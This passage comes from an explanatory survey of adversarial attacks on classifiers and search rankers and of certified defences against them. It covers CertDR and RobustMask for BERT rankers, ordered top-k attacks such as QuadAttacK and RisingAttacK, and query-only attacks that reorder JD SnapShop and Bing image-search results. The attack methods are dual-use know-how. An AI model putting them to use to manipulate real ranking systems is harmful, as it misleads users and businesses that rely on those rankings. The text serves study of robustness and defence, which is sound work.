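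For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, this limit is exact. If a share p of the noisy copies gets the target label, then after an edit of length R the share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A rival's share q can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + R/σ). The target stays first as long as its lower limit is above every rival's upper limit.

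Pushing the target out of the top k is harder, because k rivals must overtake it at the same time. Suppose σ is 0.5, the target has a share of 40 per cent and three rivals have 20 per cent each. An edit shorter than 0.15 cannot move any single rival ahead of the target. Pushing the target out of the top three requires all three rivals to overtake it, and they compete with one another for the same noisy copies, which helps the defender. An edit of length 0.21 can lower the target to 25 per cent and raise the three rivals together to 75 per cent, which is just enough for a four-way tie. The certificate therefore covers every edit shorter than 0.21. In general, Jia and colleagues take the k strongest rivals, calculate such a limit for the weakest one, the weakest two and so on up to all k, and use the longest.

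The true shares are unknown, so the defender estimates them from noisy copies of each image. Jia and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. For 62.8 per cent of test images, they certified that the correct label stayed in the top five under any edit shorter than 0.5. The figure was 57.8 per cent for the top three and 46.6 per cent for first place.

Those edits are very small. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness step out of 255 is already an edit of length 1.5. More noise extends the guarantee to larger edits but makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays in the top k, so the label could fall from first to fifth without violating it. Jia and colleagues leave certifying the order to future work.

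### Certificates for search results

Text needs a different kind of noise, because words don't have brightness values. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022; a different team from the one that developed RetrievalGuard), introduced a method called CertDR. CertDR is designed for an attacker who edits a document but not the query. The attacker may replace every word, but only with synonyms from a list that the defender knows.

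CertDR makes many copies of each document, randomly replaces each word with one of its near neighbours in meaning, and averages the scores, which run from 0 to 1. If a word and its synonym have nearly the same neighbours, swapping them hardly changes the average. If a document has twenty replaceable words, and each shares at least 98 per cent of its neighbours with every synonym, an attacker can raise the average score by at most 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33. No lower document can enter the top K if the document in place K leads the next one by more than the attacker can raise any lower document's score.

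Wu and colleagues tested 200 queries on a collection of short passages and 200 on a collection of full web pages. With BERT, a pretrained language model, as the ranker, they certified the top ten for 9.5 per cent of queries on the passages and 3.0 per cent on the web pages. For first place alone, the figures were 14.0 and 15.5 per cent. They note that text classifiers achieve higher certified shares. One reason is that each list contained 100 documents, and a top-ten certificate requires all 90 lower documents to stay out. An attacker who doesn't mind which document gets in needs only one to succeed.

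The certified share doesn't fall steadily as K grows. On the passages it was 7.5 per cent for the top four but 15.0 per cent for the top five, because the fifth passage could often climb one place while those below it couldn't. The protection made the search results worse. On the web pages, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the top ten, fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

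Documents can still move in a certified list. When Wu and colleagues ran a known synonym attack on the web-page lists that had passed the top-ten test, 40 per cent of the attacked documents rose in rank. The certificate allows this, since a document can climb from 80th to 11th without entering the top ten.

*RobustMask*, a preprint from December 2025, drops the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. The attacker may replace up to a fixed number of words with anything. The defender scores copies of the passage, each with a random selection of words hidden, and averages the results. The edit has no effect on copies that hide all the changed words. If 52 words of a 58-word passage are hidden and the attacker changes three, at least one changed word is visible in 28 per cent of copies, so the average score can rise by at most 0.28.

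The preprint reports a certified top ten for 58 per cent of queries, against CertDR's 9.5 per cent. The 58 per cent is not a proven guarantee, because the main theorem as printed contains an error. It multiplies the share of affected copies by the probability of each pattern of hidden words, which sets too low a limit on how far an edit can raise the average score. For a two-word text with one word hidden in each copy, changing one word affects half the copies and can raise the average score by 1/2, but the theorem allows no more than 1/4. The method also estimates the effect of an edit from randomly chosen word positions, although a guarantee has to cover the worst edit.

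The preprint also claims to certify over 20 per cent of top-ten candidates against changes to up to 30 per cent of their words. If 17 words are changed in the same 58-word passage, then even with 52 words hidden, 89 per cent of copies show at least one changed word. A correct bound of this kind would therefore need an enormous gap between the tenth and eleventh scores. Hiding words may still be a useful defence. With BERT, hiding 90 per cent of them cut the success of keyword stuffing, an attack that inserts the query into a document, from 92.9 to 11.9 per cent. But this result covers only one known attack, while a certificate has to cover every attack within the budget.

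| | Jia and colleagues | CertDR | *RobustMask* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker edits | The image to classify | A candidate document | A candidate document |
| Permitted edits | Any edit below a Euclidean length | Any number of words, known synonyms only | A limited number of words, any replacements |
| Intended guarantee | The correct label stays in the top k | No lower document enters the top K | No lower document enters the top K |
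| Reported share | 62.8% of images (top five, length below 0.5) | 9.5% of queries on passages, 3.0% on web pages (top ten) | 58% of queries (top ten), with an error in the proof |

The percentages in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because each method allows different edits. The last two differ in whether they limit the number of changed words or the choice of replacements.

A certificate can fail even when no attack exists. CertDR looks for the largest possible rise among all the lower documents, so one document with many synonyms can make the test fail even if it starts in 90th place and could never reach the top ten. A certificate can also fail because the scores were estimated from too few random copies. Jia and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no guarantee based only on the labels' shares can cover larger edits than theirs does. For any larger edit, some classifier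 with the same shares would lose the target from its top k, but the classifier in use may be a different one and may withstand much larger edits. With BERT, CertDR certified no top-20 list of web pages for any of the 200 queries, but that result alone isn't enough to tell how many of those lists an attacker could break.

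## How a desired order is written as constraints

Even when an allowed edit would produce the order an attacker wants, the attacker still has to find that edit. Projected gradient descent needs a loss that falls as the scores approach the desired order. The simplest such loss adds up the pairs of candidates that are in the wrong order.

### Adding up the pairs

Suppose candidate i should outrank candidate j. The hinge loss for this pair is

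[s_j − s_i + β]₊

where s_i and s_j are the two scores and β is the lead that the attacker requires. As in the 2020 attacks by Zhou and colleagues, negative values count as zero, so the loss is zero once i has the required lead. For a full order of k candidates, the attacker adds up the losses of all k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Order Attack, the method in the relative-order paper by Zhou and colleagues, uses a sum of this kind on image search.

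The required lead, β, rules out ties. If β were 0, the input (0, 0) in the A, B, C example would give a loss of zero for every order, because all three candidates score 0.

The total loss can fall while the loss for one pair rises. Say the attacker wants the order C, A, B and sets β to 0. At x = (1, 0.5), C trails A by 0.5 and B by 0.6, and A trails B by 0.1, so the total loss is 1.2. A higher score for A would reduce the loss for A and B but increase the loss for C and A by the same amount. These effects cancel, so the gradient step moves x along C − B, regardless of A. At (0.8, 0.6), the total loss is down to 0.8, but A now trails B by 0.2, up from 0.1.

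Only inputs with negative numbers can produce the order C, A, B, but the cancelling also happens in orders that are easier to reach. Suppose ten candidates start in the reverse of the desired order. Raising the score of the candidate that belongs in first place would help in all nine of its pairs. Raising the score of the candidate that belongs in fifth place would help in five pairs and hurt in four. These effects mostly cancel, so moving that candidate does little to reduce the loss.

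### Ordered top-k attacks

An attacker who wants certain candidates in the first k places, in a given order, also has to keep them above all the others. Zhang and Wu studied this goal on classifiers and called it an ordered top-k attack. With n classes, k − 1 inequalities put the chosen labels in order, and another n − k keep the last of them above each remaining class. The total is n − 1 for any k. For a classifier with 1,000 classes and a k of 20, 19 inequalities order the chosen labels and 980 keep the rest below them, for a total of 999.

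Paniagua and colleagues explain why an attacker might want to control the order of a classifier's labels. They imagine a tool that sorts mammograms into seven levels of cancer risk, and an attacker who wants to delay a patient's treatment. The result looks plausible if the top three labels are moderate, low and minimal, in that order, but a doctor could become suspicious if they are low, very high and minimal.

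For a single target, the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the score of the strongest other class minus the target's score, or zero if the target is ahead. Zhang and Wu extended it to an ordered list of targets by summing one such term per target. The i-th term compares the i-th target with the strongest class that isn't among the first i targets. Apart from ties, the sum is zero only when the whole order is right. The attacker minimizes the length of the edit plus λ times this sum, where λ sets how much the order counts relative to the edit's length. Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so Zhang and Wu tried nine values for each image, with either 30 or 1,000 steps per value (written 9 × 30 and 9 × 1,000).

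Adversarial distillation specifies a probability for every class and searches for an edit that brings the network's output close to those probabilities. The first target gets a logit of 10, and each later target gets 0.3 less than the last. If all the other classes get a logit of 0, softmax turns five targets among 1,000 classes into probabilities of 33, 24, 18, 13 and 10 per cent, with 1.5 per cent left for the other 995 classes. Another version gives slightly higher logits to classes whose names are close in meaning to the targets. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when all the probabilities match. It is the sum of p log(p/P) over all classes, where p is the network's probability for a class and P is the specified one.

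Zhang and Wu tested both losses on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, with randomly chosen targets. The table shows the average success rate on ResNet-50 and, in brackets, the average Euclidean length of the edit.

| Goal | Search | Carlini–Wagner | Adversarial distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 9 × 30 | 99.9% (1.27) | 99.9% (0.70) |
| One label | 9 × 1,000 | 100% (0.52) | 100% (0.47) |
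| Five labels in order | 9 × 30 | 29.3% (7.94) | 80.7% (5.13) |
| Five labels in order | 9 × 1,000 | 100% (2.16) | 100% (1.35) |

This is a fairly direct test of whether orders are harder, because the network and the attack methods stay the same. With the long search, producing five ordered labels took an edit 2.9 times as long as producing one label when the attack used distillation, and 4.2 times as long when it used the Carlini–Wagner loss. The ratio depends on the attack because each length is only an upper bound on the smallest edit. With the short search, the attacks also failed many times on the ordered labels.

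The size of the edit also depended on which labels were chosen. With the long search and distillation, an ordered list of the five wrong labels that the network had scored highest on the original image needed an edit of 0.65, close to the 0.58 that single labels needed in the hardest cases tested. The five lowest-scoring labels needed 1.47.

### Losing an order already achieved

Paniagua and colleagues found a weakness in the extended Carlini–Wagner loss. In their example, a classifier has five classes, the attacker wants 2, 3, 1 as the top three, and the current order is 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. The three targets are already in the right relative order, and the attacker only has to move classes 4 and 5 below them. But class 4 is the strongest rival in all three terms, so the loss is

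3s₄ − s₂ − s₃ − s₁

which contains no comparison between the targets. If the pixels affect class 1 more strongly than classes 2 and 3, the next step can produce 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. The targets now fill the top three places in exactly the reverse of the desired order.

This doesn't register as a success, because class 1 now outranks class 2 and the loss is above zero. Later steps can repair the order, but the weakness wastes steps, which matters most when the attacker has few of them. That fits Zhang and Wu's results, where the same loss succeeded in 29.3 per cent of cases with 30 steps per weight and in all of them with 1,000. The sum over pairs has a similar weakness, since a pair in the right order adds nothing to it. A positive β helps, because the pair starts adding to the sum again before the two candidates swap places.

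An attacker only needs each target to score higher than the next, but distillation specifies probabilities, which also fix the size of every gap and the arrangement of all the classes the attacker doesn't care about. The later targets also have very little effect on the divergence. With twenty targets spaced 0.3 apart, swapping the first two would raise it about 220 times as much as swapping the last two. This may partly explain why Paniagua and colleagues found that distillation often fails completely with more than ten targets.

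### The shortest edit that satisfies every constraint

An attacker can avoid these losses by looking directly for the shortest edit that satisfies all the inequalities. If the scores are linear, this is a quadratic program, which means minimizing a squared length subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers find the exact answer.

Suppose the attacker in the A, B, C example wants A to lead B by at least 0.1. The constraint is (A − B) · x ≥ 0.1, or 0.2x₁ − 0.6x₂ ≥ 0.1. At (1, 0.5) the left side is −0.1, so the edit has to raise it by 0.2. By the margin formula, the shortest edit that does so has length 0.2/0.632 = 0.316. It moves x to (1.1, 0.2), where A scores 1.1 and B scores 1.0. C's score drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

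Suppose the shop also hides any product that scores below 0.3, and the attacker needs C to stay visible. C's score is x₂, so the second constraint is x₂ ≥ 0.3. With x₂ at 0.3, the first constraint requires x₁ to be at least 1.4. The shortest edit therefore ends at (1.4, 0.3) and has length 0.447, 41 per cent longer than before. There, A scores 1.4, B 1.3 and C 0.3.

A constraint is binding when the shortest edit only just satisfies it. Both constraints are binding here. If the shop hid only products below 0.1, C's score of 0.2 after the first edit would keep it visible, and the attacker would not need a longer edit. The number of constraints is therefore a poor measure of an attack's difficulty. An ordered top-k attack on ImageNet has 999 constraints, but a class that stays far below the targets has no effect on the shortest edit.

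The binding constraints also determine the edit's direction. The edit (0.4, −0.2) is a combination of their vectors, 2(A − B) + 1C. The numbers 2 and 1, called multipliers, give the relative rates at which the edit lengthens as each constraint is tightened. Raising A's required lead from 0.10 to 0.11 lengthens the edit by 0.045, while raising C's minimum score from 0.30 to 0.31 lengthens it by 0.023, about half as much.

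### Why a weighted sum trades one goal against another

Most attacks turn the constraints into a weighted sum instead. In the same example, the attacker could minimize half the squared length of the edit, plus u times any shortfall in A's lead, plus v times any shortfall in C's score. The best edit depends on the weights u and v.

| Weights | x after the edit | Length | A's lead over B (needs 0.10) | C's score (needs 0.30) |
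|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 5, v = 5 | (1.4, 0.3) | 0.447 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| u = 5, v = 0.5 | (1.25, 0.25) | 0.354 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| u = 1, v = 5 | (1.2, 0.3) | 0.283 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

When both weights are larger than the multipliers, 2 and 1, the sum gives the same answer as the quadratic program. If v is smaller than its multiplier, shortening the edit lowers the sum by more than keeping C visible does, so C disappears from the shop. If u is too small, A's lead is too small. Someone attacking a neural network doesn't know the multipliers, and choosing very large weights to be safe can leave the edit much longer than necessary when the search is short.

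Song, Jin and colleagues used such a sum in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) to attack systems that give an image several labels at once. In one of their scenarios, a spammer wants a spam picture to pass as harmless but keep its label "scenery", so that people who like scenery see it. Their method searches for the weight by multiplying it by ten or halving it, depending on whether the last attempt succeeded. It keeps the edit that satisfies the most constraints, breaking ties by choosing the smaller edit. An attacker who needs one particular constraint satisfied may therefore get an edit that satisfies only the others.

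Goals can also conflict directly. In *When Measures are Unreliable*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) try to hide one correct label, such as "cat", without an obvious drop in the system's measured accuracy. To make up for the missing label, the attack also has to raise other correct labels, such as "table" and "chair", into the top k. They first write these goals as a constrained optimization problem, then relax it into a sum that weights both goals equally. A step can reduce this sum by raising "chair" even if "cat" stays in the top k.

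With hard constraints, the attacker may get no edit at all. If the budget in the A, B, C example limited edits to length 0.4, no edit could satisfy both constraints, and the quadratic program would have no solution. A weighted sum would still produce a compromise, such as an edit that puts A first but hides C.

### QuadAttacK step by step

Quadratic programming needs linear constraints, but a neural network's scores aren't linear in the pixels. QuadAttacK, the method of Paniagua and colleagues, therefore treats the network as two parts. The first and much larger part turns the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, z. The second part is the last layer, which multiplies z by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed number for each class, so the scores are linear in z.

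The attack begins by writing the order as a matrix with one row for each inequality. Each row has a 1 for the class that should score higher, a −1 for the class that should score lower, and zeros elsewhere. For the order 2, 3, 1 among five classes, the four rows put class 2 above class 3, class 3 above class 1, and class 1 above classes 4 and 5.

A solver then finds the feature vector ẑ that satisfies all the rows and lies closest to the image's current feature vector. The program requires a lead of 0.2 in each comparison, which keeps ẑ slightly inside the region that gives the desired order instead of on its edge.

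Next, the attack changes the image so that its feature vector moves towards ẑ. Its loss combines the distance between the two vectors with the size of the edit so far, and it computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels by back-propagation. It takes one gradient step, projects the pixels back into the valid range, computes the new feature vector, and solves the quadratic program again. It repeats this cycle 30 or 60 times.

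This helps keep the attack from losing an order it has already achieved. If class 2 outscores class 3 at both the current feature vector and ẑ, it also outscores class 3 at every point on the straight line between them, because the scores are linear in z. An attack that followed this line would keep every pair that was already in the desired order. But the gradient step follows the line only roughly, because the attack changes pixels, not features. The program also doesn't require ẑ to be the feature vector of an actual image. For example, ResNet-50's features can't be negative, but the program allows negative values in ẑ.

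### Results for up to twenty ordered labels

Paniagua and colleagues tested QuadAttacK on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and two transformers, ViT-B and DEiT-S. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with five random lists of targets per photograph. With one target and a single run of 30 steps, the attack succeeded in 98.8 to 99.9 per cent of cases on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B, with edits of average length 1.26 to 1.52. With five ordered targets and the same search, it succeeded in 92.8 per cent of cases on DenseNet-121 but only 46.9 per cent on ViT-B.

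The table gives the average results for longer searches. The lengths, in brackets, cover successful attacks only.

| Labels in order | Search | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B | DEiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 × 30 | 99.5% (1.61) | 99.3% (1.49) | 75.3% (2.98) | 95.3% (1.96) |
| 10 | 9 × 30 | 99.3% (3.55) | 99.6% (2.85) | 5.5% (3.78) | 42.3% (3.29) |
| 10 | 1 × 60 | 99.8% (5.06) | 99.6% (4.63) | 84.8% (5.08) | 97.8% (3.76) |
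| 15 | 1 × 60 | 94.0% (6.44) | 98.5% (6.18) | 70.6% (6.28) | 93.1% (5.55) |
| 20 | 1 × 60 | 25.5% (7.74) | 91.8% (7.80) | 59.6% (8.65) | 75.0% (7.04) |

Longer lists of labels required longer edits on every network. Going from five labels to ten roughly doubled the edit's length on the two convolutional networks, where nearly every attack succeeded. The lengths for twenty labels probably understate the difficulty, especially on ResNet-50, because they exclude images where the attack failed.

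The success rates depend heavily on how long the search runs. On ViT-B, a search with 30 steps for each of nine weights put ten labels in the desired order in only 5.5 per cent of cases. With 60 steps per weight, the rate was 98.0 per cent, and the average edit was shorter, at 3.33. Nearly all of these orders were therefore reachable, but the 30-step search missed most of them. The low rate for twenty labels on ResNet-50 may also reflect too short a search.

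The older losses did much worse. With ten labels and a single run of 60 steps on ResNet-50, distillation succeeded in 10.0 per cent of cases, against 99.8 per cent for QuadAttacK. With fifteen or twenty labels, neither distillation nor the extended Carlini–Wagner loss succeeded. Comparing the methods by number of steps favours QuadAttacK, because each of its steps requires solving a quadratic program. On ResNet-50 it ran 2.47 steps per second, against 32 for distillation. But distillation reached only 20.2 per cent even with 540 steps, which take less time than 60 steps of QuadAttacK.

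The largest change to any pixel value in the twenty-label attacks averaged between 7 and 9 per cent of the full range. Researchers often treat changes below 8/255, or about 3 per cent, as invisible. These attacks minimized the Euclidean length of the change, so an attack designed to limit the largest pixel change might need less. QuadAttacK often leaves only small gaps between the scores of neighbouring targets, as expected of a method that looks for the nearest vector with the right order. A lead of 0.2 makes one label only 22 per cent more probable than the next, so a slight later change to the image could swap them. Edits made on one network also don't transfer easily to another.

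### A quadratic program on the pixels

The closest feature vector doesn't always correspond to the closest image. Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, add that QuadAttacK becomes much less effective when it has more than 20 targets and is limited to about 30 steps. Their new method, RisingAttacK, applies the constraints to the image itself.

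RisingAttacK uses the gradient of each score, as the margin formula does, to approximate the network linearly around the current image. The desired order then becomes a set of linear constraints on the pixels. The attack solves the resulting quadratic program, recalculates the gradients at the new image and repeats. With all 1,000 classes and 150,528 pixel values, each program would be too large for a short search, so the attack condenses the scores to 101 when there are twenty targets. It first minimizes the change from the current image, to reach the desired order quickly. Once it has that order, it searches for images closer to the original.

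Each edit is a combination of perpendicular directions that the attack computes from the gradients of the constraints. It corresponds, in pixels, to the combination 2(A − B) + 1C in the example. In tests with up to thirty ordered labels on four ImageNet models, RisingAttacK consistently beat QuadAttacK on a measure that combines success rate with the size of the edit. Both attacks require white-box access.

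### When only the set matters

Some attackers need certain candidates in the top k but don't care about their order. *T_kML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) studies this goal on systems that annotate an image with the k highest-scoring labels. Its loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the k targets' scores. No k labels can have a larger total than the top k, so the loss is never negative. Unless scores tie, it is zero only when the targets fill the top k.

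To avoid sorting the scores at each step, they introduce a threshold λ (a different quantity from the weight above) and minimize

Σ [λ − s_i]₊ + Σ [s_j − λ]₊

where i runs over the targets and j over all the other labels. Every target has to score above the threshold and every other label below it. The attack adjusts the threshold and the image together. There is one term for each label instead of one for each pair, and no term compares one target with another.

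In the A, B, C example, suppose the attacker wants B and C as the top two, in either order. A scores 1.0 and C scores 0.5, so any threshold between those values gives a loss of 0.5, which is A's lead over C. An edit slightly longer than 0.35 puts C ahead of A and gives the order B, C, A. An attacker who wants C first and B second needs an edit of 0.67. A set of five labels allows 120 orders, and the attacker needs only the easiest one, so the smallest edit for the set is never larger than the smallest edit for any one of those orders.

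Larger sets were even harder to produce. Hu and colleagues attacked one network trained on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 possible labels, and another trained on MS COCO, which has 80. The table shows how often the targets filled the top k.

| Targets | VOC, k = 3 | VOC, k = 10 | COCO, k = 3 | COCO, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring wrong labels | 96.6% | 86.4% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Random wrong labels | 89.8% | 76.4% | 99.9% | 94.5% |
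| Lowest-scoring wrong labels | 75.8% | 57.0% | 91.4% | 73.1% |

These rates aren't comparable with QuadAttacK's because the networks, images and search settings differ. An older loss that Hu and colleagues adapted to the same task gives a fairer comparison. At each step, it compares only the lowest-scoring target with the highest-scoring rival. For the ten lowest-scoring labels, it succeeded in 39.1 per cent of cases on VOC and 59 per cent on COCO, well below the rates in the table.

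An attack that only just meets its constraints can fail if the system shows a longer list. Hu and colleagues also built an attack that replaces an image's correct labels in the top three with any wrong labels. It worked on 99.6 per cent of the VOC images and all the COCO images. When they counted the top five instead, it worked on only 3.6 per cent of the VOC images and 26.5 per cent of the COCO images, because correct labels often stopped just below third place.

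Hu and colleagues assumed white-box access. *GSBA^K* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the classifier's output probabilities to aim for a chosen top-k set.

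## Why trial and error without gradients stalls

An attacker outside the company that runs a ranker usually can't compute its gradients, so they have to submit an edited input, look at the list that comes back, and try again. Zhou and colleagues list several obstacles to this in their relative-order paper. Search services show only the top of the list, rarely show scores, and may block anyone who sends too many queries. The list also stays the same until one candidate's score passes another's, and any exact order of several candidates is only one of many possible orders. Some search methods handle these obstacles much better than others.

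### Flat feedback

In the A, B, C example, the original list is B, A, C, and every edit shorter than 0.158 leaves it unchanged. Suppose the attacker wants A first and moves x by 0.15 in the best direction. A now trails B by 0.005 instead of 0.1, but the list hasn't changed. It wouldn't have changed after a move of 0.15 in the worst direction either, so an attacker who sees only lists can't tell which edit to extend, as they could if they saw the scores.

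Longer random edits solve this problem only when the input contains few numbers. When x has two numbers, a move of 0.2 puts A ahead of B in about 21 per cent of directions. A Fashion-MNIST picture has 784 pixel values, so a random edit of length 0.2 typically moves it only about 0.007 in any particular direction, and almost all of the edit goes in directions that don't help.

The attacker can still find a useful direction from flat feedback by averaging over many trials, but each step then takes many queries. Suppose they repeatedly add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both numbers in x. Around the original x, A outranks B in 5.7 per cent of trials. Around a point 0.05 closer to the boundary, A outranks B in 14.0 per cent, even though both points return B, A, C without the noise. This share changes smoothly as x moves, so it has a gradient that the attacker can estimate and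 follow. With a standard deviation of only 0.02, A would almost never outrank B, and the averages would be as flat as the lists.

### How rare an exact order is

If all orders were equally likely, an attacker who relied on luck would almost always find a given order of five candidates within 1,000 independent trials. That order would come up about eight times on average, and the chance of missing it entirely would be about 1 in 4,300. With ten candidates, the attacker would have no realistic chance, because a given order would come up only about 0.0003 times on average.

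Random search does far worse than that in practice. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, with 1,000 queries and five candidates, it put only about 65 per cent of the pairs in the desired order. The trials clearly don't spread evenly over the 120 possible orders. A small edit usually leaves the order the same or close to it, and some orders may need a larger edit than the cap allows.

Counting the possible orders also overstates the difficulty for a search that builds on partial success. Ten candidates form 45 pairs, and an attacker can keep an edit that corrects one pair and start the next trial from there, instead of having to guess the whole order at once. But this requires a measure of partial success that works on the short list a shopper sees.

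### Scoring a list that is cut short

Zhou and colleagues call their measure short-range ranking correlation. It gives each pair of chosen candidates +1 if both are in the visible list in the desired order, and −1 if they are in the wrong order or either is missing from the list, then averages over all pairs. When all the chosen candidates are visible, the measure equals Kendall's tau.

Suppose a shop stocks A, B, C and the product D = (0.9, 0.5), but shows only the top three results. The attacker wants the order A, B, C and has edited x to (1.06, 0.32), which makes the full order D, A, B, C. The chosen products are in the right relative order, so tau is 1. But C isn't shown, so only the pair A and B counts as right, and the short-range correlation is (1 − 2)/3, or about −0.33. This correlation can be computed without scores, and it penalizes edits that push a chosen product off the page.

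Order Attack uses this measure in place of the pairwise hinge loss when the attacker has no gradients. For each search image, the researchers took the top 5, 10 or 25 results as the chosen candidates and drew a random order for them, so the measure starts at about 0 on average. They attacked a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 trained on Stanford Online Products. They ran 10,000 attacks per setting, with 1,000 queries per attack.

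### Five ways to search

All five search methods they compared use only the lists the ranker returns. Random search draws each trial independently from the whole range the cap allows and keeps the best one. Beta-Attack, which the researchers adapted from an attack on classifiers, starts the same way but gradually shifts towards pixel changes that have scored well. Particle swarm optimisation moves a group of trial edits towards the best ones found so far.

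Natural evolution strategies (NES) and simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimate a gradient by the averaging described above. They try many small random changes around the current edit, weight each change by its result, and add up the weighted changes. They then use this estimate to take a step of projected gradient descent. The two methods differ mainly in how they draw the random changes.

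The table shows the average short-range correlation on Fashion-MNIST with a cap of 4/255, when the attacker can see the full list.

| Search method | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 25 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.309 | 0.242 | 0.123 |
| Beta-Attack | 0.360 | 0.323 | 0.163 |
| Particle swarm | 0.381 | 0.337 | 0.190 |
| NES | 0.416 | 0.377 | 0.217 |
| SPSA | 0.407 | 0.400 | 0.236 |

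The two methods that estimate a gradient for the edit did best in every column, and their advantage over random search was larger for longer orders. With 25 candidates, SPSA scored 0.236, nearly twice as high as random search. But that score means only 62 per cent of the pairs were in the desired order, compared with about half for an unedited photograph.

On Stanford Online Products, all five methods searched over 3,072 numbers, each controlling a block of pixels, instead of the photograph's 150,528 pixel values. This raised the score for five candidates from 0.192 to 0.283 with NES and from 0.151 to 0.229 with random search. Only particle swarm optimisation did not improve. With fewer numbers to search, a random change is less likely to go in a useless direction.

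### What more queries achieve

A larger query budget helped at first and then hardly at all. These are the scores for five candidates on Fashion-MNIST, again with a cap of 4/255 and the full list visible.

| Queries | Random search | NES | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.233 | 0.309 | 0.292 |
| 500 | 0.291 | 0.380 | 0.365 |
| 1,000 | 0.309 | 0.416 | 0.407 |
| 5,000 | 0.318 | 0.431 | 0.421 |
| 10,000 | 0.320 | 0.438 | 0.433 |

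NES did as well with 100 queries as random search did with 1,000. Increasing the queries from 1,000 to 10,000 added only 0.011 to random search's score and 0.022 to NES's. A limit of 1,000 queries therefore explains little of the shortfall in this setting, although a limit of 100 lowers every method's score a lot.

The attacks that produced the complete order usually did so quickly. In 1,000 further SPSA attacks on Fashion-MNIST, with the top 50 results visible, 106 produced the exact order of all five items, after an average of 226 queries. On the product photographs, 66 did, after an average of 214. Most of the others failed even with 1,000 queries.

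The white-box version of Order Attack helps to separate the orders that no edit within the cap can produce from those that the search missed. The white-box attack used for this comparison should ignore whether the candidates stay near the top, because a search that sees the full list isn't penalized for losing them either. On Fashion-MNIST, with a cap of 4/255, this version reached 0.561, against 0.416 for NES. On the product photographs, with a cap of 4/255 or less, it reached 0.93, while the best gradient-free search reached 0.28. Edits that produced nearly the whole order therefore existed for most of the products, but the gradient-free searches didn't find them.

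### Candidates that drop out of view

The white-box edits that reached 0.93 would be useless in a shop. They moved the five products from the top five places to an average of about 975th, where no shopper would scroll down to see their new order.

The next table shows what happens on Stanford Online Products when the attacker can see less of the list. The cap is 4/255.

| Search method | 5 candidates, full list | 5 candidates, top 50 | 5 candidates, top 5 | 25 candidates, full list | 25 candidates, top 50 | 25 candidates, top 25 |
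|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.229 | 0.216 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| NES | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.139 | 0.259 | 0.136 | 0.027 |
| SPSA | 0.284 | 0.287 | 0.154 | 0.229 | 0.130 | 0.025 |

Limiting the visible list to the top 50 products barely affected attacks on five products. When the list had only enough places for the chosen products, scores for attacks on five products fell by about half, and with 25 products every method did little better than leaving the photograph unchanged. In a list that short, any other product that enters pushes out a chosen one, and every pair that includes the missing product then counts as wrong.

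A larger cap made this worse. With five products and a cap of 16/255, NES reached 0.368 on the full list but only 0.152 with the top 50 visible and 0.030 with the top five. On the full list, these edits moved the five products to an average of about 1,280th place. A perfect search would never do worse with a larger cap, since small edits would still be allowed. NES moved too far from its starting point, and the products dropped out of the visible part of the list. SPSA stayed closer and scored 0.144 with the top five visible.

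Methods that estimate a gradient have particular trouble when all the chosen products are out of view and stay out of view after every small random change. Every trial then scores −1, so the estimated gradient is zero or meaningless. Zhou and colleagues therefore start from the unedited photograph, although many attacks on classifiers start from a random edit.

A defence can even make this part of the attack easier. The researchers repeated the SPSA attack on a network trained with their 2020 defence, which keeps the search image's point from moving far. With a cap of 16/255 and the top 50 visible, the defence cut the score for five products from 0.303 to 0.069 but raised it for 25 products from 0.103 to 0.162. This is probably because a point that moves less keeps more of the 25 products in view.

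### Tests on two commercial services

Zhou and colleagues also tried SPSA on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese online retailer, which returns 50 products for each photograph. In their main example, they kept the first of the top five in place and reversed the other four. The attack found an edit with a cap of 1/255 after 200 queries, in about 170 seconds. The service returns similarity scores, but the researchers ignored them to make the test harder.

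That example shows that an attacker can sometimes impose a full order of five products on a live system. The chosen order was favourable, though, because it left the first product where it was, and the researchers had found in earlier trials with random edits that a cap of 1/255 seldom moved that product. With a cap of 4/255, usually only one to three of the five products stayed in the top 50, and with 16/255 almost all disappeared.

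Larger tests with random orders and 100 queries per attack gave weaker results. On JD SnapShop, the average score was 0.187 for ten products and 0.039 for 25. Microsoft's Bing image search reacted less to tiny edits, so the researchers raised the cap on edit size to 8/255. The average score on Bing was 0.452 for five products, 0.152 for ten and 0.001 for 25. For five products, individual attacks scored from −0.4 to a perfect 1.

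The attack can't reorder products whose scores stay tied, so some orderings were out of reach. When the researchers searched JD SnapShop with a picture of a machine-learning textbook, the products in places 22 to 50 all had the same score. With a picture of a graphics card, the products in places 7 to 9 were tied.

In these experiments, random search is weak, and so is every tested method when the order is long or the visible list is short. But a search that estimates a gradient using only the returned lists makes real progress on short orders.

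### Estimating a gradient from rankings alone

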